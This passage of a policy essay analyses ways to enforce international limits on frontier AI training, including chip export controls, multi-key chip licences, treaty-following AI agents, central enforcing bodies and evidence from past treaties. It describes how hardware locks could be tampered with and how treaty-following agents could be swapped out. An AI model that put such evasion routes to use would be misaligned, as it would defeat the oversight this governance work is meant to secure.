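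The organisation would decide whether B had fallen below the standard, and individual states would impose the consequences. If members had to close their markets when it withdrew B's certificate, its finding would in effect be an order, and the organisation would be an enforcing body. It would not be one if members could choose how to respond.

Other proposals concentrate on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international agency had found to comply with safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a multilateral council set the thresholds and lists, while each country kept the power to enforce them. States already control arms exports in roughly this way under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

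China would certainly be hurt by losing its export markets. But if nearly all manufactured goods come to involve AI at some stage, banning them would mean ending most trade with China, and few governments would want to bear that loss. Withholding chips would do less economic harm to the states imposing the penalty, but that threat is already weaker than it was. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts. To the extent that China already does without them, it is in Burma's position, and other states would have to offer it chips for joining the treaty before they could threaten to take them away.

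The United States depends on chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea and on Dutch chipmaking machines, so in principle those countries could hurt it badly. But all three depend on American protection and would probably hesitate, much as Antigua did. Of the potential enforcers, China is best placed to penalize the United States on its own.

States can also withhold access to finished models, but doing so can harm the supplier. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July.

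Another weakness of conditional supply is that the seller loses control of a chip after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume an ability to check how buyers use chips, catch smuggling through third countries and block access through cloud services, but do not provide it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks on chips' location, users and uses that could be in place within about a year. But even perfect checks would not let A control the thousands of chips already in B's building. If A refused to sell B more, B could still finish its training run with the chips it had.

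### Chips that need several states' keys

Shared keys would give one state some control over chips that another already has. A chip would do large-scale work only with a valid licence, which would expire after, say, a month. Renewing the licence would require digital signatures from several governments. If enough of them refused to sign, the chip would stop doing large-scale work when the licence expired.

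*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a related form of joint oversight. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would create an agency and require manufacturers to meet common standards. The hardware would report its use to both the agency and its owner. The parties could see from these reports how the chips were being used, and shared keys would also let them stop that use.

The key-holding states would decide whether B had broken the treaty, and the number of signatures required would determine how easily they could act. If A and B held the only two keys and every licence needed both, either could shut down the other's chips at the next renewal. If five states held keys and any three were enough, B could keep its chips running with the support of two allies. Raising the requirement to four would let any two states stop B, but also blackmail it. B might reasonably fear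 that A would invent a violation to cripple B's economy, so the treaty would need a tribunal that could rule within days.

This design comes closest to solving the problem of tankers that sail despite sanctions. Other states must keep renewing permission to use a chip, so they can end that permission simply by letting it lapse. A short licence would also let them act early, perhaps before B had a model good enough to protect it from later sanctions.

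Locking AI chips would immediately affect both the United States and China, because neither can train a frontier model without large numbers of them. A small state with a key would have as much formal power as a large one, though the large state could still pressure it. To keep the response proportional, the lock could apply only to large clusters, so that hospitals and banks would not be affected.

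All of this assumes that the locks work and that B has no other chips. B would have physical control of the hardware and a strong reason to tamper with it. Chips made before the agreement would have no lock, and B might be able to make unlocked ones in its own factories. Each country would also have to let its rival help decide whether its most valuable computers kept running, which either government would find hard to accept.

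### AI agents that follow the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that obey their users' instructions unless obeying would violate a particular treaty. Suppose B's government relies on such agents to write training code and manage its data centres, and an official tells them to prepare a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which the treaty forbids. The agents would refuse but carry on with their other work, so B would lose their labour only on the forbidden run.

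The agent would interpret the treaty itself, so no government or court would have to find a breach first. Interpretation could be hard in a case like the three jobs of 5 × 10²³ operations. The article considers having agents apply the Vienna Convention's general rules of interpretation, or writing special rules and an arbitration body into the treaty. Otherwise, A's and B's agents might each read the same limit in their own government's favour.

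The more work the United States and China hand over to agents, the more a refusal by those agents would hurt them. For now, either country could give the refused job to human engineers or to an agent without the restriction. Each country would therefore need to know which agents the other was using and how they were configured, and the article acknowledges that such monitoring could expose sensitive information. The article also covers only agents that states deploy, so a treaty based on this design would need further rules for private companies' agents.

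The article describes treaty-following agents as a "self-executing" commitment, which is accurate only while B leaves them alone. They would be useful against an official who wanted to break the treaty without the government's approval, and against agents that would exploit loopholes on their own initiative. But they give A nothing to withhold, so if B's leaders replaced them with agents that would obey those leaders, A would have to fall back on markets, chips or keys.

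## The view that frontier AI needs a central enforcing body

Export bans and shared keys work only if enough states act together and in time, and supporters of a central enforcing body doubt that they will.

### Why AI might need one

The main reason for a central enforcing body is that the harm could be irreversible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, starts from the fear that an uncontrolled superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity. A penalty afterwards would not undo that, so somebody has to stop the training run. Four thousand chips could pass the agreement's limit in about a week. Governments that first have to compare intelligence, call a meeting and agree on sanctions would probably be too late, but a body with standing authority could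 order a halt on the day its inspectors noticed the run.

One violator might also be enough. Suppose 20 states could train a dangerous model, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18% a year and 87% over a decade. By the November 2025 agreement's estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody restrained the rest, another developer might catch up in a couple of years.

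If C breaks the limit, each of the other 19 states would also like the rest to take on the burden of punishing it. A body that can order all of them to act makes it harder for any state to avoid doing its share.

States may also disagree about whether there was a breach, as A and B might over the three jobs of 5 × 10²³ operations. If A acts on its own reading of the treaty, its allies may think A is the one breaking it. They would find it easier to join A after a ruling from a body they all accept, and a ruling might also stop A from attacking a building that only runs existing models.

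Finally, developers can move their training abroad. A company based in A might rent a data centre in C, which never signed the treaty, train a model there and sell it in A. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. A could ban the sale of models trained unlawfully abroad, but to enforce the ban, its regulator would have to know what the company did in C.

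These arguments don't all support the same institution. A tribunal could settle the dispute over the three jobs, and a cross-border inspectorate could trace the company's training run, both without punishing anyone. Irreversible harm and the temptation to leave the work to others are better reasons for a body that can give orders. But an order to stop a training run achieves little unless somebody is willing to carry it out.

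### What the proposals would create

Proposals for AI treaties vary widely in how much they centralise power. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online companion to a 2025 book on superintelligence, shares many clauses with the November 2025 agreement but gives more power to an international agency.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Public AI safety institutes would examine models above a compute threshold, and development would stop if they found the risk unacceptable. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a ban on systems above 10²⁴ operations, with regulation starting at 10²¹. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards and monitor companies and data centres, supported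 by the Secure Chips Agreement.

| Proposal | Who inspects | Who finds a breach | Who imposes consequences | How far they go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 agreement | The parties, especially the United States and China, coordinated by a technical body | A council of the United States and China, by consensus | The council orders some measures; states do the rest | Loss of chips, sanctions, military strikes |
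| Companion draft | The agency's own inspectors | A 15-member council, by majority | The council orders some measures; states do the rest | The same |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National safety institutes and accredited private auditors; international inspectors are optional | The safety institutes | Each state, within its territory | A pause in development |
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | States report their own hardware; an agency is left to later talks | No designated body; states report suspects to the Security Council | Each state, and the Security Council if it chooses | Stopping a training run, or whatever the Council agrees on |
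| International AI Agency | The agency | The agency or the exporting states | Chip-exporting states | Loss of access to large quantities of advanced chips |

The council in the November 2025 agreement counts as an enforcing body, because it can find a violation and require a state to give up its AI hardware. But its only initial members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so either of them could block a ruling against itself, which no other state could do.

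Suppose A and B are these two countries, and A asks for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The agreement takes this idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The AI agreement instead requires the council to reach consensus before an inspection, so B can block it. A's inspectors would still work at the sites B had declared, where any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs their approval. For a secret site, A would have to rely on its own intelligence.

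If that intelligence is credible, the agreement lets A take "Protective Actions" without waiting for a ruling. These range from sabotaging a data centre by hacking to bombing it. Except in emergencies, A must first try milder measures such as sanctions. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The council reviews the action afterwards, but A could block a finding against itself. So the two most important parties would have to enforce the agreement against each other themselves, and hope that a nuclear power would not retaliate for an air strike.

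Its legal basis is also weak. The agreement cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model, let alone preparing to train one, is not obviously an armed attack. Under Article 103, members' Charter obligations override their other treaties, so states can't expand their right to use force by signing an AI agreement. The text also permits strikes on countries that never joined, for which the legal basis is weakest.

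The companion draft gives no state a veto. On its 15-seat council, the permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats and the other ten are elected. If everyone votes, eight members can send inspectors to an American or Chinese site, with access due within 24 hours, or rule that a violation has occurred. Of the five proposals, this comes closest to an enforcer that could rule against the strongest states. But the inspected state has a say in who joins the inspection team, and the agency has no forces of its own. It can call for sanctions and recommend Protective Actions, but states would have to carry them out.

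The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is less centralised than the abstract of Scholefield and colleagues' paper suggests. The abstract gives the safety institutes "authority to pause development", but the recommendations make each state responsible for enforcing a pause. Security rules may also prevent an institute from fully examining models built in another country. That country's own institute would then judge the models, and other countries would have to trust its verdict.

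Miotti's treaty commits states to negotiate in good faith over an agency and to settle their disputes by peaceful means of their choice, but it initially creates no enforcer or inspectorate. Perhaps its most practical clause requires each state to test emergency plans for halting a training run before or just after it crosses the limit. Such plans would help a state stop a reckless company, but they wouldn't restrain a government that wanted the model.

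The International AI Agency would be an enforcing body if its findings obliged exporters to withhold chips. Otherwise, it would only carry out inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* does not say whether the findings would be binding in this way. It also says the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, in which case it would have no authority over one of the two leading developers.

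Other writers would go much further. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new institutions. One is for a "global watchdog agency" with legal power to intercept and halt unlawful projects to build artificial general intelligence. Another is for an enforcement agency that the Security Council could back with force in extreme cases.

### Inspectors in Vienna, enforcers in New York

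People who want "an IAEA for AI" are referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. If inspectors find a problem, the director general reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors, which votes on whether the state has broken its obligations.

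Under Article XII of the agency's Statute, the board reports a state's non-compliance to the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still doesn't comply, the board can cut off technical aid and ask for the return of materials supplied through the agency. The state can also lose its privileges as a member. Strictly speaking, these are enforcement powers, but a government determined to build a bomb is unlikely to give up for the sake of technical aid. Stronger measures are up to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force but doesn't have to act.

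Critics of the comparison say that AI is software and can't be counted like uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* replies that training a frontier model takes huge amounts of equipment and electricity, which inspectors can monitor. This is a good answer for the training run, but B could copy the finished model in minutes and hide it.

The same paper rejects the charge that the IAEA has failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea left it and then tested one. Four exceptions in half a century may be a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but the same record would be disastrous for superintelligence if a single violator were enough to cause a catastrophe.

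### Iran

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz that Iran had not declared. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and in December 2006 it imposed its first sanctions, more than four years after the plant became public. More sanctions followed, including severe American and European ones. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief.

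This was the nuclear model at its best. Inspectors established the facts, the Council added pressure, and negotiators reached an agreement. It's hard to say how much the UN sanctions contributed, because the American and European measures caused much of the economic damage.

The 2015 deal also included a way around the veto, which diplomats called the snapback. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any participant in the deal could complain of a serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

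The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the following day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. In August France, Britain and Germany triggered the snapback, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September.

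Countries still disagree over whether the restored sanctions are valid. Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026) reports Iran's position that the Europeans' attempt to restore the sanctions was invalid and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Russia and China also say the UN measures have ended.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, while the committee responsible for UN sanctions on Iran was paralysed (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). A week later Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to extend independent monitoring of the sanctions (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Eleven of the Council's 15 members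 had voted for it (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). By October the United States was seeking a new body to do the monitoring.

As intended, no veto could stop the snapback from restoring the sanctions. But administering them took further decisions, which Russia and China could block. An AI treaty could copy the reversed vote, for example by letting B's chip licences expire unless a council renewed them. It would also have to give the inspectors a permanent mandate and budget, so that nobody could disable the system by refusing to renew them. The snapback's 30 days would be too slow if B could finish its training run in a week.

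The Iran case also shows the limits of a ruling by a central body. The board ruled that Iran had broken its obligations, but two of the Council's five permanent members still deny that the resulting sanctions are in force. Individual states responded militarily, as they would under the November 2025 agreement, which cites the strikes of June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes damaged the nuclear sites, but they also caused inspectors to lose much of their access.

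North Korea avoided inspections by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and UN sanctions haven't made it give up its nuclear weapons. The November 2025 agreement is meant to prevent this kind of escape. A state must give 12 months' notice before it leaves, and during that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions. But a departing state could refuse to give up its chips, and the other states would then have the same enforcement problem as before.

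### A court for developers

The IAEA's safeguards bind governments, but companies and their researchers do most frontier AI development. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce therefore recommends studying the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Pearce considers the Court the leading example of a multilateral body that enforces international obligations on people rather than states.

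Pearce is particularly worried about what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company profits in one country from AI development that was unlawful in another. He thinks some international oversight is necessary because no national regulator can be expected to review everything a company does around the world.

Two features of the Court could be useful for AI. Under the principle of *complementarity*, the Court takes a case only if no state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. In an AI version, B's prosecutors would have the first chance to act against a company that broke the limit, and an international prosecutor would step in if they were protecting the company. Part 9 of the Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, also obliges members to arrest suspects and supply evidence. Investigators would need such help if the company was in one country, its engineers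 in a second and its chips in a third.

Personal liability might also deter people who would not be affected by sanctions on a state. An engineer who could be arrested while on holiday abroad has a reason to refuse an illegal project or report it. The November 2025 agreement suggests that states might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence at humanity's expense.

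Pearce concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the Court tries people and not companies, the crimes it tries may seem far worse than training a large model, and states are unlikely to give an international criminal court power over AI. The Court also has no police, and neither the United States nor China is a member. Vladimir Putin was under a warrant from the Court when he visited Mongolia in 2024, but Mongolia, a member, did not arrest him. The judges found that Mongolia had broken its obligations and referred the matter to the other members. A similar court for AI could help against a rogue company, but it would be much less useful against a government that had itself ordered the training run.

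### Would the strongest states accept it?

The obvious objection to a central body is that the states most able to build dangerous AI could veto its decisions. A treaty can prevent this by letting a majority decide, as in the companion draft, or by barring a state from voting on its own case. But the United States and China might refuse to join a body that could outvote them. The November 2025 agreement accepts this and argues that the distribution of power in its council should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities".

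Its drafters also argue that governments would accept far more if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. They admit that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. As the models of the AI race suggested, leaders who were that worried would need less policing anyway. A central body is most useful when governments are worried enough to sign an agreement but might still cheat, and those governments are less likely to accept its authority.

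A more modest option is for the two powers to watch each other and use the body to control everyone else. This would at least deal with compute havens. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* acknowledges that states might resent a chip regime for the same reason that many resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows some countries to have a dangerous technology and forbids it to the rest. It says the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, might object.

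### Whether the body itself would be dangerous

An organisation able to decide who may own large numbers of AI chips would be extremely powerful. In the November 2025 agreement, the head of the technical body can immediately tighten some limits for up to 30 days, and the council can amend the treaty without the consent of the treaty's other members, so two governments could rewrite the rules for everybody else. Maas and Villalobos discuss one critic, Howard, who argues that central control over frontier AI would mainly benefit already powerful companies and criminals willing to steal their models.

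The drafters reply that the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they write, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also think that narrow powers, transparency and control by several states would reduce the risk of abuse. However, a council of two governments is a rather weak form of multilateral control. The drafters' reply is a reasonable argument against letting the race continue, but it is less convincing against a weaker institution, such as an inspectorate that publishes its findings and leaves the response to states.

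Some treaty proposals would add to the concentration by giving an international laboratory the exclusive right to train models above the limit. Scholefield and colleagues recommend against any such exemption, so that the same rules apply to everyone.

### Whether asking for an enforcer prevents an agreement

A treaty with a weak inspectorate might be better than no treaty, and insisting on a strong enforcer could result in no treaty at all. Drexel and Depp, two other critics in Maas and Villalobos's review, think that even if an IAEA for AI were technically feasible, states would find such intrusive oversight prohibitively hard to negotiate. Scholefield and colleagues report that several researchers consider any new treaty or agency unrealistic in the near future and prefer to build on existing forums and non-binding standards.

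Supporters usually reply that states can start small. The November 2025 agreement includes a possible sequence of steps, beginning with a joint American and Chinese declaration. Among other things, the declaration would commit both countries not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The next steps are secure communication channels, annual confidential disclosures and advance notice of the largest training runs, followed later by binding limits and inspections. A framework convention similarly sets out broad duties first and leaves the details to later protocols, as the UN climate convention did.

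The IAEA grew gradually too, but it took decades. It adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation only after the treaty of 1968, and gained its strongest inspection powers in 1997, forty years after it was founded. An AI agency may not have that much time. The November 2025 agreement cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, a level that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, far below the threshold at which any of these treaties would require oversight.

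Starting small is therefore a good answer to the political objection only if the early steps include something that can work quickly. Advance notice of training runs, inspectors with a permanent mandate and a panel able to rule within days would all help A respond to B's building, and none of them requires either government to accept a higher authority. A power to punish the United States or China would be much harder to obtain, and requiring it in the first treaty would probably delay the other measures.

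## What past treaties and experiments show about enforcement

Insisting on a strong enforcer could delay an AI treaty, so it matters how much penalties change what states do. Researchers have studied this by pooling statistics on many treaties, comparing individual treaties closely, and running experiments in which students act as states.

### The largest pooled study

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and a large team published the biggest study of treaty effects in 2022, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Of these, 82 reported their results in enough detail to pool. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier, says the analysis covered 53 treaties.

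The team counted a treaty as having an enforcement mechanism if it provided for a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose. Fines and expulsion from a treaty body would qualify, but an export ban that one country imposed on its own initiative would not.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what they were meant to, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Of the four design features it compared within those five areas (complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement), only enforcement was associated with better results. The paper concludes that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

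This is the best statistical evidence for the claim that enforcement is necessary, but it has several weaknesses. The first is how the team combined the studies. To compare child labour with air pollution, it converted every result to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by the uncertainty in the estimate. An improvement of 1 percentage point with a standard error of 0.4 scores 2.5, and so does an improvement of 20 points with a standard error of 8. The pooled scores therefore measure how clearly researchers detected an effect much more than how large it was.

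A treaty with no measurable effect may have had an effect that researchers couldn't detect. Poirier and Hoffman concede that many of these treaties have been studied too little. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst result, as it was linked to more child labour, but every UN member except the United States has ratified it, so there are almost no countries outside the treaty to compare with. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards. If so, some of the bad results may reflect which governments signed rather than what the treaties did.

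The team also found larger effects when researchers measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, which is puzzling because a penalty clause can't operate until the treaty is in force. Governments may change their conduct early because they expect penalties later, or, as Poirier thinks, the negotiations themselves may persuade them. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

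Trade treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, but this may not show that other treaties can do without one, because trade has a kind of enforcement built in. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade partners exchange benefits, so each has something to withdraw. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. If one country tortures its prisoners, another gains nothing by torturing its own. A limit on AI lies somewhere in between, because each country cares very much whether the others comply but may not want to respond to a violation by training a dangerous model.

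The study also covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it excludes two-party treaties like the one between A and B. Poirier reports better results for treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries, which is mildly encouraging for an agreement led by the United States and China.

### States choose which treaties have penalties

Comparing treaties with and without penalty clauses may not show whether the clauses improve compliance. Governments choose which treaties include them, and their reasons may also affect whether they comply.

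For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half have a provision for settling disputes. The share is under a third for environmental agreements and about twice as high for human rights agreements.

Koremenos's main claim is that states design agreements to fit the problem they face. To test this fairly, she had two separate groups of researchers assess the problems and the agreements (Koremenos 2009, a working paper with the same title as the book). One group judged what made cooperation difficult in each case, such as a temptation to cheat or uncertainty about what others were doing. The other recorded what each agreement provided by answering more than 500 questions about its text.

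States may leave penalties out of an agreement because they do not need them. In radio frequency coordination, for example, a state that switches to another frequency mostly harms itself. Koremenos (2014) adds that something outside the text may enforce the agreement instead. *What's left out and why?* (Koremenos 2013) tries to distinguish these cases by predicting from the underlying problem which agreements should contain formal enforcement, then examining those that do not fit the prediction. If a powerful member can punish violators informally, for example, the parties may see no reason to write a penalty down. A study that codes such an agreement as having no enforcement will then attribute its success to goodwill.

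The resulting bias can go in either direction. Suppose there are 100 easy treaties, which states keep 90% of the time with or without penalties, and 100 hard ones, which they keep 40% of the time without penalties. The table compares two scenarios.

| | Penalties raise compliance with hard treaties to 70% | Penalties have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties with penalties | 80 hard, 10 easy | 10 hard, 80 easy |
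| Average compliance with penalties | 72% | 84% |
| Average compliance without penalties | 81% | 49% |

The pooled study could be biased in two directions. States may put penalties in the treaties that need them, which would make penalties look harmful even if they help a great deal. Or governments may accept penalties only in treaties they expect to keep anyway, which would make penalties look very effective even if they do nothing. Koremenos's findings on treaty design suggest that the first bias is real, and Downs and colleagues' point about orchestras choosing easy music suggests that the second is too. Nobody knows which is larger.

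Researchers can reduce this difficulty by comparing agreements that tackle similar problems. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell argues for this in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, because a problem's structure affects both the rules states choose and the results they get. He had already found an unusually good comparison in shipping.

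### Two rules for the same tankers

Oil tankers used to wash their tanks with seawater and pump the oily mixture overboard. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, says about 0.4% of a cargo, or some 400 tons on an average voyage, clings to the tanks. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, addressed the problem in two ways at once.

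One set of rules limited how much oil captains could discharge. Near the coast, a discharge could not leave any visible trace of oil. Farther out, a ship could release up to 60 litres per mile, but no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole voyage. For a ship carrying 100,000 tons, that was under 7 tons, so the crew had to keep more than 98% of the residue on board.

The other rules required owners to fit equipment. Depending on its age, a tanker needed separate tanks for ballast water, a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil, or both. Separate ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a new ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Careful washing procedures could meet the discharge limits and save about $17,000 of oil per voyage. Most shipping states opposed the equipment rules.

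*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found that tanker owners complied more with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, even though the equipment rules cost them more. By 1991, well over nine in ten tankers had the equipment required for their age, while violations of the discharge limits remained common. Both rules applied to the same countries and the same industry over the same period, so differences between countries can't explain the gap.

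The limits on tanker discharges were hard to enforce at every stage. An aircraft had to catch the ship in the act, and if the discharge was on the high seas, the case then went to the courts of the country where the ship was registered, which often had little interest in pursuing it. Equipment rules were easier to enforce because an inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had the equipment, and the port could detain a ship that didn't. Each day of detention costs the owner a lot of money, and the port doesn't need a court in the ship's country of registration to approve it.

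The two rules differed in more ways than the threat of detention. The equipment was easier to observe, and a tanker could not sail without it unless builders, insurers and the societies that certify ships cooperated, which prevented many violations. Mitchell credits the combination of better visibility, credible penalties, the use of existing inspectors, and prevention. His comparison shows convincingly that a treaty's design can change behaviour, but not how much the penalty contributed.

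A compute limit on each AI training run resembles the discharge rule, because B can break it at any time inside a closed building. A rule that every large chip must carry a working meter or lock resembles the equipment rule. Manufacturers could build in the device, and inspectors could check it long before anyone trained a model. The comparison is weaker where governments are the likely violators, because tanker owners were private companies that wanted to enter foreign ports, and no government's security depended on dumping oil.

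### Weapons treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a violation can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit declared sites and check the destruction of stockpiles.

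The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and served as one of its three depositaries. Around the time it joined, it began to expand its germ weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Within a year the United States suspected that the anthrax had come from the plant, but it had no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any finding in the Security Council. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

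Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country within a year. But Syria had not declared everything. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and by October a joint UN and OPCW team had concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The OPCW's members responded by giving the organisation the power to identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

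In Syria, where there were inspectors, an official finding took less than seven months, compared with about thirteen years for Sverdlovsk. Inspectors also supervised the removal of a large arsenal during Syria's civil war. But they did not stop the government from hiding part of it, and losing a vote was a trivial penalty for a government accused of gassing its own people.

The comparison is flawed because the Soviet Union was a superpower, while Syria was a small state that joined the convention under threat of American bombing. That threat and Russian pressure probably did more to empty Syria's declared stockpile than anything in the convention. Syria's later attacks also left victims whom doctors outside government territory could examine. A secret laboratory or B's training run would leave much less evidence.

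The great powers' conduct under the chemical treaty is a fairer comparison with the Soviet case. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both under inspection. Neither had much reason to fear a penalty, but both stockpiles were old and expensive to guard, so destroying them was a smaller sacrifice than it seems. In 2018 Britain blamed the Russian state for poisoning a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent of a type the Soviet Union had developed. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, which the convention allows at suspected sites. The inspectorate has therefore shown that it can verify what powerful states declare, but it has never had to search one for hidden weapons.

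### Trade bans and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rabe (2026), in a study of its design, still calls it the "gold standard". It is also the favourite example of people who think penalties work, because it restricts trade with non-members. Members had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with them and eventually refuse some of their goods that contained CFCs.

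Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions with attracting nearly every state. They punish countries for staying out, which his theory treats as the main difficulty. Once most countries have joined, an outsider loses most of its suppliers and customers. The threat is also credible, because members lose little by refusing to trade CFCs with the few countries still outside.

The Montreal Protocol included trade restrictions from the start, but China and India refused to join. They changed their minds after June 1990, when the parties agreed to create a fund that would pay developing countries for the cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade threat seems to have mattered more to South Korea, which exported many manufactured goods. Chemical companies had meanwhile developed substitutes, so giving up CFCs became cheaper each year. Because the threat,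 the fund and the falling cost of giving up CFCs all encouraged countries to join, nobody can say what the threat would have achieved alone.

Countries that fall behind on their obligations under the Montreal Protocol mostly get help. The parties can suspend a violator's privileges, but they have treated this as a last resort. When Russia said in 1995 that it couldn't meet the deadline for ending CFC production, the other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and agreed on a timetable. Donors paid to close the factories, and production stopped in 2000.

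A more recent violation is closer to the AI problem. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical whose production should have ended by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. A second team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell without any trade penalty from the other parties. China's government had little to lose by stopping a few companies from making cheap insulating foam. Scientists took about six years to notice and report the change even though they could detect the gas from stations in other countries, and training a model releases nothing so distinctive into the air.

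According to *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy*, newer environmental treaties go further in this direction, relying on help with compliance and ruling out suspension of a party's rights. A state that expected to violate a treaty would also favour gentle procedures, so their popularity with governments doesn't prove that they work.

### Kyoto's enforcement branch

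The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had the formal penalties that most environmental treaties lack. It limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012, and a committee with an "enforcement branch" could rule on violations. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, and it lost the right to sell emission permits.

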